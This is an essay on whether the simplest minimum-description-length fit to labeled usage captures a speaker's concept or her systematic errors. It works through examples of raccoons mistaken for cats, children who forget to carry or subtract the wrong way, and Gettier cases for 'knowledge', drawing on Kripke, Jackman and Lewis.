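# Whether the simplest fit to labeled usage captures the concept or the labelers' mistakes

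## How a simplicity rule sorts past uses into correct uses and mistakes

People work out what a speaker means by a word mostly from the things she applies it to. A lexicographer does this with quotations, and a machine-learning system does it with examples that people have labeled. Some of the uses in any such record are mistakes, and nothing marks them as mistakes. A learner that treats every use as correct builds the mistakes into the meaning, so it needs a reason to discard some uses and keep others. One proposal is that the concept is whatever gives the simplest good fit to the record, and that the uses outside that fit are the speaker's errors.

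In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, the philosopher Henry Jackman describes a speaker who sees a raccoon some way off, in bad light, and calls it a "cat". Suppose she does this with every raccoon she sees under those conditions. Either her word "cat" covers distant, badly lit raccoons, or she is wrong about them. Nearly everyone would say she is wrong, but it is harder to say what in her use of the word makes her wrong.

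Each time the speaker, or *labeler*, applies the word to something or refuses to, she produces a *label*, either "cat" or "not a cat". The *extension* of the word is the set of cases it correctly applies to. Her *intended concept* is what she means by the word, and her labels are wrong when they don't match it. If she intends the ordinary concept, the extension of her "cat" contains no raccoons, so her "cat" labels for distant raccoons are *systematic errors*, meaning errors that recur on a class of cases one can describe. A *random error* follows no pattern in anything the learner can observe. For example, she might say "not a cat" of a tabby in plain view because her attention wandered, and label a similar tabby correctly the next time.

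### The shortest description of a record

The usual way to measure which good fit is simplest is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 (Grünwald and Roos, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019). It is based on the idea that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares two strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole string.

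For labels, Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treat the idea as a communication problem. Two people have the same table of objects and their attributes, but only the sender's copy includes the last column, which gives each object's class. The sender must transmit that column exactly, in as few bits as possible. (Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use the same arrangement for neural networks, with Alice sending labels to Bob, who already has the inputs.) With two classes, sending the column directly takes one bit per label. In a *two-part code*, the sender instead transmits a hypothesis that predicts the labels from the attributes, followed by an *exception list* of the places where the prediction fails. The receiver recovers the column by applying the hypothesis and reversing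 the predicted labels at those places.

The total description length is L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis. MDL picks the hypothesis that minimizes this sum. A crude hypothesis takes few bits to state but leaves many exceptions to list, while one that covers every exception may add more bits than it saves. The simplicity proposal adds one step, which is to treat the exceptions to the chosen hypothesis as the labeler's mistakes.

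There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose which *k* of *n* labels are exceptions, so listing the exceptions takes lg C(*n*, *k*) bits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. Quinlan and Rivest also add a few bits to state how many exceptions there are, but this addition is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, give the same sum, bits for the classifier plus lg C(*n*, *k*), and regard most uses of MDL in classification as essentially equivalent to it.

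The length of the hypothesis is harder to define, because it depends on the language in which the sender writes it. The most general measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in some general-purpose programming language that prints the data and then halts. Switching between two such languages changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends this result to labels by showing that all two-part codes that are universal, in a comparable sense, reach the same minimum length up to an additive constant.

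### The raccoons in a short record and in a long one

Suppose 2 percent of the things the labeler judges are distant, badly lit raccoons. She calls all of them "cat" and makes no other mistakes. One hypothesis is the ordinary concept, which covers only cats. Another is the ordinary concept with an *exception clause*, an addition that predicts the whole class of deviant labels so that they don't have to be listed. In this case the clause is "or a raccoon, if far off and in bad light". Suppose it takes 60 bits to state. Since both hypotheses include the ordinary concept, we only need to compare those 60 bits with the bits needed to list the deviant labels.

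| Labels in the record | Raccoons called "cat" | Bits to list them | Bits for the clause | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | about 12 | 60 | ordinary concept plus list |
| 400 | 8 | about 54 | 60 | ordinary concept plus list |
| 450 | 9 | about 61 | 60 | concept with the clause |
| 1,000 | 20 | about 138 | 60 | concept with the clause |

With up to 400 labels, MDL returns the ordinary concept and puts the raccoons on the exception list, which means that, under the proposal, they are errors. At 450 labels, it returns a concept that includes the raccoons, and the exception list is empty. The labeler's eyesight and habit are the same throughout, so whether her habit counts as error or as part of the concept depends on how many labels she has given.

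MDL is working as designed here. Quinlan and Rivest want a rule that leaves out dependencies when they are weak or appear in only a few cases, and includes them once they save bits. They aim to classify new objects accurately, and the clause serves that aim because it correctly predicts what the labeler will say about the next distant raccoon. The difficulty arises when we use the same rule to judge whether her label will be correct.

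Changing the length of the clause changes when the switch comes but does not prevent it. The sender transmits the clause only once, while the list grows with the record, and by the thousandth label each raccoon adds roughly seven bits. If the clause took 120 bits, the switch would come between 850 and 900 labels. If the language had a short word for distant, badly lit raccoons, so that the clause took 15 bits, the switch would come before the 150th label. Grünwald warns that with small samples the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the language, and a few hundred labels is a small sample in this sense.

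*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats the dependence of simplicity on language as a small-sample effect that matters less and less as learning problems grow. Its example is the philosophers' word "grue", which applies to green things before some date and to blue things afterwards. In a language that has "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" but lacks "green" and "blue", it takes a long phrase to say that something is green. The paper's argument eases the worry about grue but not the one about the raccoons, where the problem arises in the long run. In any language, the growing list eventually becomes longer than the fixed-length clause.

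The same thing can happen when the habit is inconsistent. If she calls only three in four of these raccoons "cat", then among 1,000 labels the ordinary concept leaves 15 exceptions, which take about 109 bits to encode. The concept with the clause leaves 5 exceptions, the raccoons she labeled correctly, which take about 43 bits. The clause saves 66 bits and takes 60 to state, so the concept with the clause still gives the shorter total description, by about 6 bits, and her five correct labels count as errors.

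Errors without a pattern give a different result. Suppose the 20 wrong labels in 1,000 are slips, scattered over all sorts of animals in all sorts of light. Listing them still takes 138 bits, but now there is almost certainly no shorter clause that could replace the list, because there are too few short descriptions. Fewer than one in a thousand of the ways to scatter 20 slips over 1,000 labels have a description even ten bits shorter than the list. At 10,000 labels the list has grown to about 1,409 bits, and the proportion is no higher. So the slips stay on the list however long it gets, and MDL recovers the ordinary concept. This case suits the proposal best, and the formula assumes it. Grünwald and Langford point out that the formula treats the chance of a mistake as the same for every item, and they prove that it can mislead, even with unlimited data, when that assumption is false.

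All of this assumes that the learner can observe what the errors depend on. In Quinlan and Rivest's set-up, both parties know the attributes of every object, and the sender can use only those attributes in the hypothesis. They note that a decision tree may fail to fit perfectly because the data contain noise or because the attributes are inadequate for predicting the class. The learner may be unable to tell these causes apart. Suppose the record gives each animal's species and size but omits distance and light, and 50 of every 1,000 items are raccoons, 20 of them far off and badly lit. The learner finds those 20 labeled "cat" and the other 30 labeled "not a cat", but nothing else in the record distinguishes the two groups. Adding "or a raccoon" to the concept would remove 20 exceptions and create 30, so the 20 stay on the list of exceptions however long the record grows.

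It is a little perverse that a learner with a poor description of the cases correctly counts 20 of the labeler's uses as mistakes, while a learner with a better description counts them as correct. This also means that whether errors are random depends on the learner. The labeler's mistakes about raccoons depend on how far away the animal was, so they are systematic for anyone who can see the distance and random for anyone else.

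### Simplicity as what makes a use correct, and simplicity as evidence

How much the switch at 450 labels matters depends on the role the proposal gives simplicity. On the *constitutive* reading, an extension is correct because it is the simplest good fit. The rule then cannot get her meaning wrong, because no further fact determines what she means. On the *evidential* reading, something else determines what she means, and simplicity is fallible evidence of it. MDL does not favor either reading. Grünwald counts it among the method's merits that it makes sense whether or not a true model underlies the data.

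The best-known view of the constitutive kind comes from David Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics*, part of what makes people refer to certain properties is that those properties are more eligible to be referred to than rivals that would otherwise do equally well. Eligibility comes from naturalness, roughly how closely a property follows the real divisions in the world. Cats are a more natural class than cats together with some raccoons in poor light. *Lewis on magnetism* describes the theory as a balance in which the correct interpretation of a language does best, overall, at making the sentences its speakers accept true and assigning natural referents to their words. This resembles the balance in a two-part code. Williams (2007) offers a reason for the resemblance in *Eligibility and inscrutability*, arguing that the appeal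 to eligibility follows directly from Lewis's general account of simplicity as a virtue of theories. He also describes conditions under which eligibility picks the wrong interpretation.

Combined with the bit counts, the constitutive reading has an awkward consequence for the raccoons. At 400 labels, the extension of her "cat" excludes raccoons, and eight of her labels are mistakes. At 450, the extension includes them, and all nine of her raccoon labels are correct, including the eight that were mistakes before. A defender could accept that the word has changed its meaning. But the labeler has not changed how she uses it, and she would be surprised to hear that repeating her mistakes had made them correct.

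The simplicity rule gives a stable but wrong meaning if we apply it to all of her *dispositions*, that is, how she would respond to each case if someone asked her, whether or not anyone ever does. This is more natural than applying it to a particular stretch of talk, and the meaning no longer depends on which stretch we pick. But she could be asked about far more cases than any actual record contains. If distant raccoons keep their 2 percent share of those cases, a list of them is longer than the clause that counts them as cats. Under the rule, her "cat" would therefore have covered distant raccoons all along.

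The defender might instead measure fit as the share of labels that a hypothesis gets right. The ordinary concept then scores 98 percent and the concept with the clause 100 percent, however long the record is, so the choice between them no longer depends on the record's length. But the code lengths no longer determine how much simplicity should count against two percentage points of fit, so the defender needs some other way to set that. Quinlan and Rivest allow for weights on the two parts of the description, and they acknowledge that setting the weights amounts to choosing in advance how strongly to be biased against large trees or against large numbers of exceptions. A fixed weight would only delay the switch to the concept with the clause, as doubling the clause's code length did. To prevent the switch, the weight on the hypothesis has to grow with the record, and the main reason to want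 such a weight is a prior belief that the raccoons are mistakes.

The evidential reading avoids this problem because it allows a long record to be misleading, but it must still explain what makes one meaning the correct one. In Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a skeptic argues that no fact about a speaker settles what she means by a word, partly because people are disposed to make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists ten kinds of fact that the skeptic considers and rejects, including the fact that a certain meaning is the simplest hypothesis about the speaker.

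The lecture handout *The paradox and the solution* (2020) sets out the comparison with electrons that is central to Kripke's treatment of simplicity. Physicists cannot observe electrons directly, so they prefer the hypothesis that most simply explains what they do observe. A being that could see electrons would not need to rely on simplicity. Simplicity can guide physicists because there are facts about electrons for a hypothesis to get right or wrong. The skeptic denies that there are comparable facts about meaning. Miller, in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, quotes Kripke to show that, on the skeptic's view, even an omniscient being with access to every fact about the speaker would find none that settles what she meant, so the problem is not a limit on anyone's knowledge. Whoever uses simplicity as evidence of an intended concept therefore has to say what makes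 it the intended one.

Jackman holds that all of a speaker's past uses and dispositions help determine what she means, though none is infallible, and that a use is a mistake when it fits badly with the rest. For example, calling a distant raccoon a "cat" fits badly with her firmer disposition to call it a "raccoon" when she is closer and the light is better. It also fits badly with her belief, which she would affirm if asked, that cats do not turn into raccoons when someone walks up to them.

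Adding these facts to the record helps the ordinary concept less than one would hope. Her labels for nearby raccoons make no difference, because the clause applies only at a distance and both hypotheses predict "not a cat" close up. The remark about cats not turning into raccoons counts against the clause, which makes the same animal a cat at a hundred yards and not a cat at five. But if the remark is just one more item in a record of 1,000 labels, the sender can list it as an exception for about 10 bits, and the clause is ahead by 78 bits. Jackman would not count this way. He says that the best interpretation does not simply maximize the number of true beliefs, since some beliefs are central or deeply held and others hardly matter, and that an interpretation should give up the minor ones first. Plain MDL adds the same number of bits for every exception. That difference in weighting explains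 most of the disagreement between his verdict and the MDL calculation.

Quinlan and Rivest show that choosing the shortest description is equivalent to choosing the most probable hypothesis, if longer hypotheses start out less probable. How well a preference for short descriptions serves a learner depends on the subject matter, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether this kind of reasoning holds up at all for very large neural networks. If it works for the labeler, then by the thousandth label the 78 bits are excellent evidence that her labels follow the clause, which they do.

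Two explanations of that fact remain. Her "cat" may cover raccoons that are far off and badly lit, or it may cover only cats, and she mistakes distant raccoons for cats in bad light. Both explanations need the clause, the first as part of her concept and the second as a description of her eyesight. Either way the clause takes about 60 bits and leaves the exception list empty, so description length gives little reason to prefer one explanation. (The same ambiguity lets a *human simulator*, a question-answering model that reports what a human would conclude from the evidence shown to humans, match human labels perfectly without reporting what is true.) A better test is to walk her up to the animal and ask about the label she gave it from across the field. If she takes the label back, she meant only cats, but if she insists that the animal was a cat until she came near, the clause belongs to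 her concept.

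## The adder who forgets to carry

Arithmetic is a clearer example than the raccoon in bad light, because nobody disputes that 68 + 57 is 125. If someone writes 115, the only open question is what she meant by "+". Most people would say she meant addition and forgot to carry the 1 from the units column.

Kripke uses people who forget to carry to argue against *dispositionalism*, the view that a speaker's dispositions to use a word determine what she means by it. On the simplest version, a speaker means addition by "+" if she would answer every question of the form "x + y" with the sum. But some people regularly forget to carry with certain numbers, and so would give wrong answers for them. Kripke calls the function that matches all of such a person's answers, including the wrong ones, "skaddition". A dispositionalist who infers her meaning from her answers has to say that she means skaddition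 and has never made a mistake in it. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name for a different function, which equals the sum when the numbers are small enough for her to have any disposition to add them, and 5 otherwise.) Kripke's more famous example, quaddition, differs from addition only for numbers the speaker has never added, whereas the forgetful adder has already given answers that differ from the sum.

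According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dispositionalist can't simply say that she means addition and miscalculates, because that assumes what her dispositions had to establish. Its example is a speaker who answers 10 to "6 + 5", 11 to "6 + 6" and 12 to "6 + 7". A child might do this by counting on her fingers from "six" instead of "seven". Her answers fit "one less than the sum" perfectly, so we can call them miscounts only if we already take her to be adding.

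Boghossian (1989) states in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that a disposition to use a word in a certain way implies at most that the speaker will use it that way, while the word's meaning has to settle whether she should. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025) imagines a scientist who builds a copy of Alice from an old atom-by-atom scan and asks it for 68 + 57. The copy answers 125. This shows what Alice would have said, but a copy of a child who forgets to carry would answer 115 just as reliably, and nobody would take that as evidence that 115 is right.

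The simplicity proposal seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't require a rule to match every answer. We can put the answers that don't fit on the exception list and count them as mistakes. How well this works depends on how the adder forgets to carry.

### Anna, Ben and Clara

Each answer in an exercise book is a label, since it applies "the sum of 68 and 57" to one number. Suppose Anna answers 1,000 addition problems with two-digit numbers and drops a carry in 20 of them, in no particular pattern. The exception list has to record what she wrote as well as where, because an answer can be wrong in more than one way. One extra bit per mistake is enough to show whether she dropped the carry from the units or from the tens, so the list comes to about 158 bits. A procedure that never carries would be a few instructions shorter, but it would get most of Anna's answers wrong, because about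 three-quarters of additions with two-digit numbers involve a carry. Listing the places alone would then take more than 800 bits. MDL therefore selects addition and, like a teacher, counts the 20 slips as mistakes.

Ben carries correctly when adding numbers of up to six digits, but drops every carry when the numbers are longer. If 2 percent of his problems are that long, and a clause exempting them takes 60 bits, the result is similar to the raccoon case. Under MDL, his long sums are classified as mistakes after 400 problems, but as correct uses of an odd function after 450.

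People who lose track in long sums are seldom so regular. Suppose that 40 of Ben's 1,000 problems are long and that he drops the carries in 20 of those, unpredictably. The sender can still save bits by stating that all the mistakes fall among the long problems and then listing which 20 of the 40 they are. The list takes 37 bits instead of 138, so even with 60 bits for the added clause, the description is about 41 bits shorter. But the clause only narrows down where the mistakes are. It cannot be part of the function Ben means, because a function gives one answer for each pair of numbers and the clause gives none. Changing the function so that it drops the carries in long sums would make his 20 lapses count as correct and his 20 correct answers count as mistakes, so the list would be as long as before. The simplicity rule can therefore still treat Ben's lapses as errors, even though they all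 occur in long problems, because he is erratic on those problems.

Clara never carries, not even from the leftmost column, so her answer to 68 + 57 is 15. (A child who writes out that column in full gets 115.) She adds the two digits in each column and writes down only the last digit of the result. Ordinary addition needs two more instructions: pass a 1 to the left whenever a column reaches ten, and add in any 1 that arrives from the right. For Ben, the description MDL selected changed as the record grew, but Clara's answers always follow the shorter procedure. Whether the record has ten problems or ten thousand, the shortest description of her answers is that "+" means addition without carrying and that she always gets it right.

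Clara's case is worse for the proposal than the raccoon case, where the two explanations of the labels were about equally long. Here the explanation on which she is mistaken is longer, because it has to include both the full rule for addition, with carrying, and the fact that she leaves out the carrying.

This comparison assumes a language that spells addition out column by column, as a schoolbook does. Most programming languages have "+" built in, so addition takes one symbol while Clara's function takes a loop over the digits. This makes addition the simpler fit only when there are few problems. If her function takes 60 more bits to state, addition has lost that advantage by 80 problems, because some 60 of her answers differ from the sum and listing where they differ takes about 62 bits alone.

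Kripke answers appeals to simplicity by saying that it can help us choose between hypotheses but cannot supply the facts they are about. That applies to Clara too, but her case also raises a doubt that doesn't depend on his skeptic. Whatever makes "+" mean addition must single out the right answer to every problem, such as 4 for 2 + 2 and 125 for 68 + 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls this the extensionality condition and reports that most philosophers accept it. If Clara does mean addition, the simplest fit to her answers fails this condition, because it gives the wrong answer to about three problems in four.

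### Forgetting as interference

A dispositionalist might count only the answers Ben would give when rested and sober, on the grounds that his tired or drunk answers are no guide to what he means. But we then need a reason for preferring the rested answers, and it can't be that they are the right ones. Kripke raises a dilemma for appeals to ideal conditions when discussing sums too long for anyone to finish, and it applies here too. If we describe the conditions without mentioning what Ben means, nothing guarantees that he would add under those conditions, but if we mention it, the account is circular. Restricting the conditions also wouldn't change Clara's answers, because she doesn't carry even when rested.

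Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, starts from a similar worry. If we may idealize as freely as we like, every claim that something has a disposition comes out true, and Kowalenko himself counts as omniscient under the right conditions. He proposes treating such claims as a kind of curve-fitting. When we call salt soluble, we draw a smooth line through the results of many trials and assume that something interfered in the few where the salt failed to dissolve. Similarly, we call Peter "courageous" rather than "courageous, except on Monday afternoons and Fridays", much as we prefer a smooth curve to a jagged one. On this view, "Ben adds" can be true even if Ben sometimes fails to add.

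Curve-fitting needs some way to balance smoothness against fit. Kowalenko examines the Akaike information criterion, which the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober recommend. It estimates how far a family of curves is from the truth as

SOS + 2*k*σ² + constant,

where SOS is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the best curve in the family, *k* is the number of adjustable parameters (two for straight lines, three for parabolas), and σ² measures how much the data scatter around the true curve. A lower total is better. A curve that bends to meet every stray point has a small SOS but needs many parameters, and it tends to predict new data badly because it has fitted the noise.

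The criterion handles Anna's scattered slips for the same reason that MDL does, and it has the same trouble with regular mistakes. The penalty for an extra parameter stays fixed as the data accumulate, but a regular misfit keeps adding to SOS, so the criterion eventually favors the curve that fits the mistakes. Kowalenko gives an example from physics. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules have no size and don't attract one another, and van der Waals's equation adds a correction for each. The more accurate the measurements, the likelier the criterion is to favor van der Waals. That is welcome in physics, because the longer equation is closer to the truth about gases. A longer formula for Ben would be closer to the truth about what he will write, but not about addition.

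The criterion also estimates only how well a curve will predict more data of the kind already sampled, so it can't be used to judge problems unlike those in the record. Forster compares going further to drawing from one urn to predict the contents of another. If none of Ben's problems so far had more than six digits, his perfect score wouldn't show whether he carries in longer ones. Kowalenko concludes that we exclude unwanted curves by a notion of simplicity that the statistical formulas don't capture, probably with the help of pragmatic considerations. That may be so, but it does little to resolve the adder's case.

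Kowalenko's discussion of interference is more useful. The philosopher Peter Mott had proposed testing exceptions to a psychological law by repeating the experiment and rejecting the law if they keep recurring. Irregular exceptions don't count against it. By this test, as by MDL, Anna adds and Clara does not. Kowalenko objects that interference is often constant. Friction is always present in mechanics, and distraction and limited memory are always present in psychology. For most laws we expect a steady pattern of interference, so we would suspect an error if a measurement agreed exactly with the prediction.

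Physicists are justified in treating friction as interference because they can vary it. When they polish the surface or thin the air, the motion comes closer to the frictionless law. A teacher can do something similar with Ben by giving him squared paper and a row for his carries. If he then gets the long sums right, he already understood "+" and something else caused his mistakes, most likely his memory. This test works no matter how regular his mistakes are, and counting exceptions in his old exercise books can't replace it.

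The paper makes no difference for Clara, which suggests that her procedure doesn't include carrying. She may still be using that procedure to try to add, as someone can follow bad directions to a real address. Her column sums show us only the procedure, so we have to look at what else she does to find out whether she is trying to add.

### The marbles

Jackman thinks that Kripke treats the evidence for meaning like the numbers in an intelligence test that asks what comes after 1, 4, 7, 10, 13. The continuation has to agree with every number printed in the test because none of them can be wrong, but past uses of a word can be. If the possibility of error disqualified a disposition, Jackman argues, it would disqualify past use as well, and the skeptic could claim that by "plus" we had always meant "fuss", a function whose value is zero for every pair of numbers, and had misapplied the word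 every time. He calls meaning the "center of gravity" of all a speaker's uses and dispositions, so we have to look at the others to show that one of them is mistaken.

Clara's column sums agree with one another, but she presumably uses "+" for other things too. If she pushes a heap of 68 marbles together with a heap of 57 and counts them all, she gets 125. (Kripke's skeptic would ask how we know that she means counting by "count", but that doubt applies to everybody and gives us no particular reason to distrust Clara.) She would probably also agree that adding one number to another never makes it smaller, although by her method 15 + 5 is 10.

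Only some of Clara's beliefs about addition are evidence of this kind. The order of the numbers makes no difference and adding zero changes nothing, with or without carrying, so she could believe both of those things whichever function she meant. The belief that sums don't shrink is better evidence, because it is false of the function her answers follow.

Adding the marbles to the record still doesn't make MDL yield the ordinary verdict. Any full description of what Clara does has to include both the counting and the column procedure, and it takes no more bits to say that "+" stands for the result of one than of the other. If she also accepts that the two methods should agree, then at least one of them is going wrong, but we can't determine which from the bit count.

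For that we need to know which she would give up. Jackman offers one way to make this precise, though he says his argument doesn't depend on it. He imagines an idealized revision of all the sentences the speaker accepts, in which she learns of every conflict among them and decides what to abandon. Her words then have whatever meanings make the remaining sentences true. Suppose we show Clara her answer of 15 next to the 125 marbles. If she says she must have done the sum wrong, then about 750 in every thousand of her column answers were mistakes, however simple the rule behind them. If she says that heaps of marbles have nothing to do with "+", and sticks to this when we show her the other conflicts, she means the function without carrying. Jackman accepts verdicts of that sort, saying that if the skeptic did find enough entrenched uses in favor of a deviant function, this would show that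 we had, surprisingly, meant that function all along.

Coates defends the dispositionalist more directly in *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation*. He holds that a person's extended dispositions to use a word fix its extension, and that for many ordinary words a disposition to make systematic mistakes is not coherently possible. For some words this is plausible. If a man calls grass, limes and emeralds "red" in every light, and would still do so after the closest look, he seems to mean green, and it is hard to see how he could be wrong about their color.

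The word "many" matters here, however, because there are several ways to find a total and they can disagree. Someone who regularly gets the wrong total by one method can discover the error by another. "Cat" is similar, because one can walk up to an animal and look again. Coates can agree with Jackman that 15 is a mistake if Clara's extended dispositions include what she would say after counting the marbles. If they include only the sums she would write, he has to defend 15 as the correct answer for her to give.

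### Pupils who subtract the smaller digit

Schoolchildren make mistakes much like Clara's. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton tried to diagnose them by computer, using about 20,000 test items from some 1,300 pupils. For each pupil, their system looked for "bugs", small faults in a procedure that would produce the pupil's wrong answers. A well-known bug in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A pupil with this bug writes 42 − 18 = 36, because 8 − 2 is 6 and 4 − 1 is 3. Her procedure, like Clara's, is simpler than the correct one, because it leaves out borrowing.

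That is roughly 15 items per pupil, which can be enough for a diagnosis because a wrong answer carries a lot of information. Suppose a pupil gets 8 out of 15 two-digit subtractions wrong. Recording which eight she got wrong takes about 13 bits. Recording what she wrote takes nearly 7 bits per answer if it could have been any number below 100, so the whole exception list comes to about 66 bits. Picking one bug out of a catalog of 1,000 takes only 10 bits. If that bug reproduces all eight wrong answers, it gives a much shorter description than the list does, and the match is very unlikely to be luck. The simplicity rule is therefore a good way to find out how a pupil gets her answers.

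The proposal is less convincing about what pupils mean. Some pupils make errors too irregular for any bug to explain, so those errors stay on the exception list. Under the proposal, such a pupil means subtraction and often gets it wrong, while a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger means some other operation and has never made a mistake. A teacher would think both were trying to subtract, and might well be more hopeful about the pupil with the bug, who needs only one thing explained.

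Brown and Burton assume, as the teacher does, that the pupil is making a mistake, and they want to explain why she makes it. They represent a skill as a network of smaller procedures and a bug as a faulty version of one of them, so their description of a pupil includes the correct skill. This description is longer than one that only states the procedure she follows, but it suits their purpose.

A pupil's bugs can also change. Brown and Kurt VanLehn proposed in *Repair Theory* (1980) that many bugs begin with a gap in a pupil's procedure. She reaches a column where the top digit is too small, does not know what to do, and improvises. On another day she may improvise differently, and VanLehn later found pupils who switched bugs between tests, or even during a test. On the constitutive reading, where the simplest fit makes a use correct, such a pupil changes the meaning of her minus sign when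 she changes bugs. It is easier to believe that she means subtraction throughout and has never learned, or has forgotten, how to borrow. For once simplicity may favor the ordinary verdict, at least over several tests, because a list of bugs with the times she switched soon takes more bits than a single gap that explains why she always goes wrong in the same kind of column.

### Taking an answer back

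Many of these pupils would presumably take back 36 if a teacher showed them that the answer was 24. But this may not settle what they meant, and the simplicity rule may need more than a record that includes the corrections.

Suppose Clara does 50 sums that require carrying, hears the right answer to each, and accepts it. The record now has two answers from her to each problem, such as 15 and then 125, and no function can match both. Her 50 first answers are exceptions if we fit addition, and her 50 second answers are exceptions if we fit addition without carrying. The two lists of exceptions take the same number of bits, as do the clauses that could replace them ("before correction" and "after correction"), so the simplest fit is still the shorter procedure, addition without carrying. To conclude that her first answers were the mistakes, we have to give more weight to what she says after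 a correction than to what she said before it.

Clara's acceptance of 125 is some evidence that she meant addition. She abandons 15 for 125, and if she doesn't go back after seeing both, the preference is hers. But children often accept things because an adult has said them. Clara might have accepted 135 just as readily, and if so, her acceptance of 125 is poor evidence that she meant addition.

How much this matters depends on the teacher. If one in ten of his corrections is wrong, at random, then 45 of her 50 second answers are still correct sums, and the simplest good fit to the 50 is addition. If he makes a systematic error, her second answers will repeat it, and a rule that relies on corrected answers will identify that error as what Clara means. If he never carries either, he will mark all her answers right, and she won't revise any of them.

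The position Kripke develops on Wittgenstein's behalf has the same problem on a larger scale. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, this position gives up the idea that some fact about a speaker determines what she means. Members of a community may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. In a school where nobody carries, everyone could properly say that Clara means what they mean by "+". Their agreement would not help an outsider tell whether the whole school was making a mistake.

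Jackman's idealized revision ought to exclude mere deference, because Clara would then know of every conflict, including any between the teacher's answers and her own marbles. But nobody observes such a revision. We have to guess how it would go from the few corrections we have seen, which is the kind of curve-fitting Kowalenko describes. If a pupil always gives in to her teacher, those corrections will mislead us.

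We can learn more from corrections that a pupil can check. Suppose the teacher has the smaller-from-larger bug and tells a pupil who wrote 24 that 42 − 18 is 36. She can count out 42 marbles, take away 18 and find 24 left. Or she can add 18 to 36 and get 54 instead of 42. (If she adds as Clara does, she gets 44, which is still wrong.) If she accepts 36 because he is the teacher, we learn that she trusts him. But if she rejects it after checking, she is using a standard she didn't get from him, and that standard is good evidence of what she means by the minus sign.

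## The word "knowledge" and the judgments that overturned its simplest definition

If someone doubts Clara's column sums, she can count marbles. Philosophers who try to define "knowledge" imagine cases, judge whether the person in each case knows something, and compare those judgments with the definition. When the two disagree, they can usually consult only more judgments. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, recalls the philosopher Robert Cummins's comparison with Galileo's telescope. Galileo could check the telescope by pointing it at mountains on earth and then looking at them up close, but nobody has an equivalent check on judgments about knowledge.

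On the traditional definition, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she is justified in believing it, meaning roughly that she has good reasons for believing it. Philosophers call this definition JTB, for "justified true belief". Most abandoned it after 1963, when Edmund Gettier published two cases in which someone meets all three conditions but doesn't seem to have knowledge.

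A stopped clock makes a simpler example than either of Gettier's. A woman looks at a station clock that has always been reliable. It shows three o'clock, so she believes it is three, and it is. But the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet most people would say she doesn't know the time. In *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, Turri describes how to construct such *Gettier cases* by starting with a justified belief, adding bad luck that would normally make it false, and then adding good luck that makes it true anyway.

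"She doesn't know," said of a Gettier case, is a label, and it may be a mistake, as "cat" was for the distant raccoon. JTB is the short hypothesis about what "know" means. Adding a fourth condition to exclude Gettier cases gives the same concept with an exception clause. Suppose the clause takes 60 bits, one in every thousand labels for "know" concerns a Gettier case, and JTB fits all the others. As with the raccoons, the choice then changes as the record grows, and MDL selects JTB after 5,000 labels but the definition with the clause by 6,000. In a philosophy seminar, 20 of the first 100 cases might be Gettier cases. Listing those exceptions would take about 69 bits, so MDL would already select the definition with the clause. The result therefore also depends on who picked the cases, and a bit count isn't enough to show that the denials of knowledge are mistakes.

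### Whales, head-scratching and justified true belief

Weatherson thinks a simple and largely successful theory can be a reason to reject the judgments that conflict with it. He starts from Lewis's view that what a word means depends on a balance between fit with use and naturalness. He proposes four tests for a definition. It should agree with our judgments about cases, especially the firm ones, though disagreement counts less against it if we can explain why we misjudge. It shouldn't have unacceptable general consequences. It should pick out something theoretically important, and it should be simple. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief does badly on the first test, but Weatherson suspects it does better than its rivals on the other three. He concludes only that it might still be correct.

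There are precedents for correcting usage in this way. People once called whales fish, and Weatherson says that they were wrong, not using "fish" in another sense. To find this out, they needed only to see what most fish have in common, not to learn new facts about whales. In another case, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that an innocent action such as scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice replied that it is voluntary, and that saying so sounds odd because people rarely call an action voluntary without a reason, usually that it looks suspect.

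At least some of our judgments about knowledge have to go in any case. Weatherson lists four claims that many people find plausible:

- People with the same evidence know the same things.
- We know many things about the world around us.
- Some victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do.
- Nobody knows anything false.

If the first three are true, the victims know what we know, although much of it is false in their case, so no definition can fit all four claims. This makes it easier to accept that ordinary judgments contain mistakes, but it doesn't show that the denials of knowledge in Gettier cases are mistakes.

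Weatherson argues that someone who starts crediting the woman with knowledge need not have changed what they mean by "know". Natural properties are scarce, he says, so people can change their use of a word a good deal before a different property becomes the best candidate for its meaning. He thinks the long failure to repair JTB suggests that no other natural property is nearby. If so, even people who deny that the woman knows may mean justified true belief by "knowledge".

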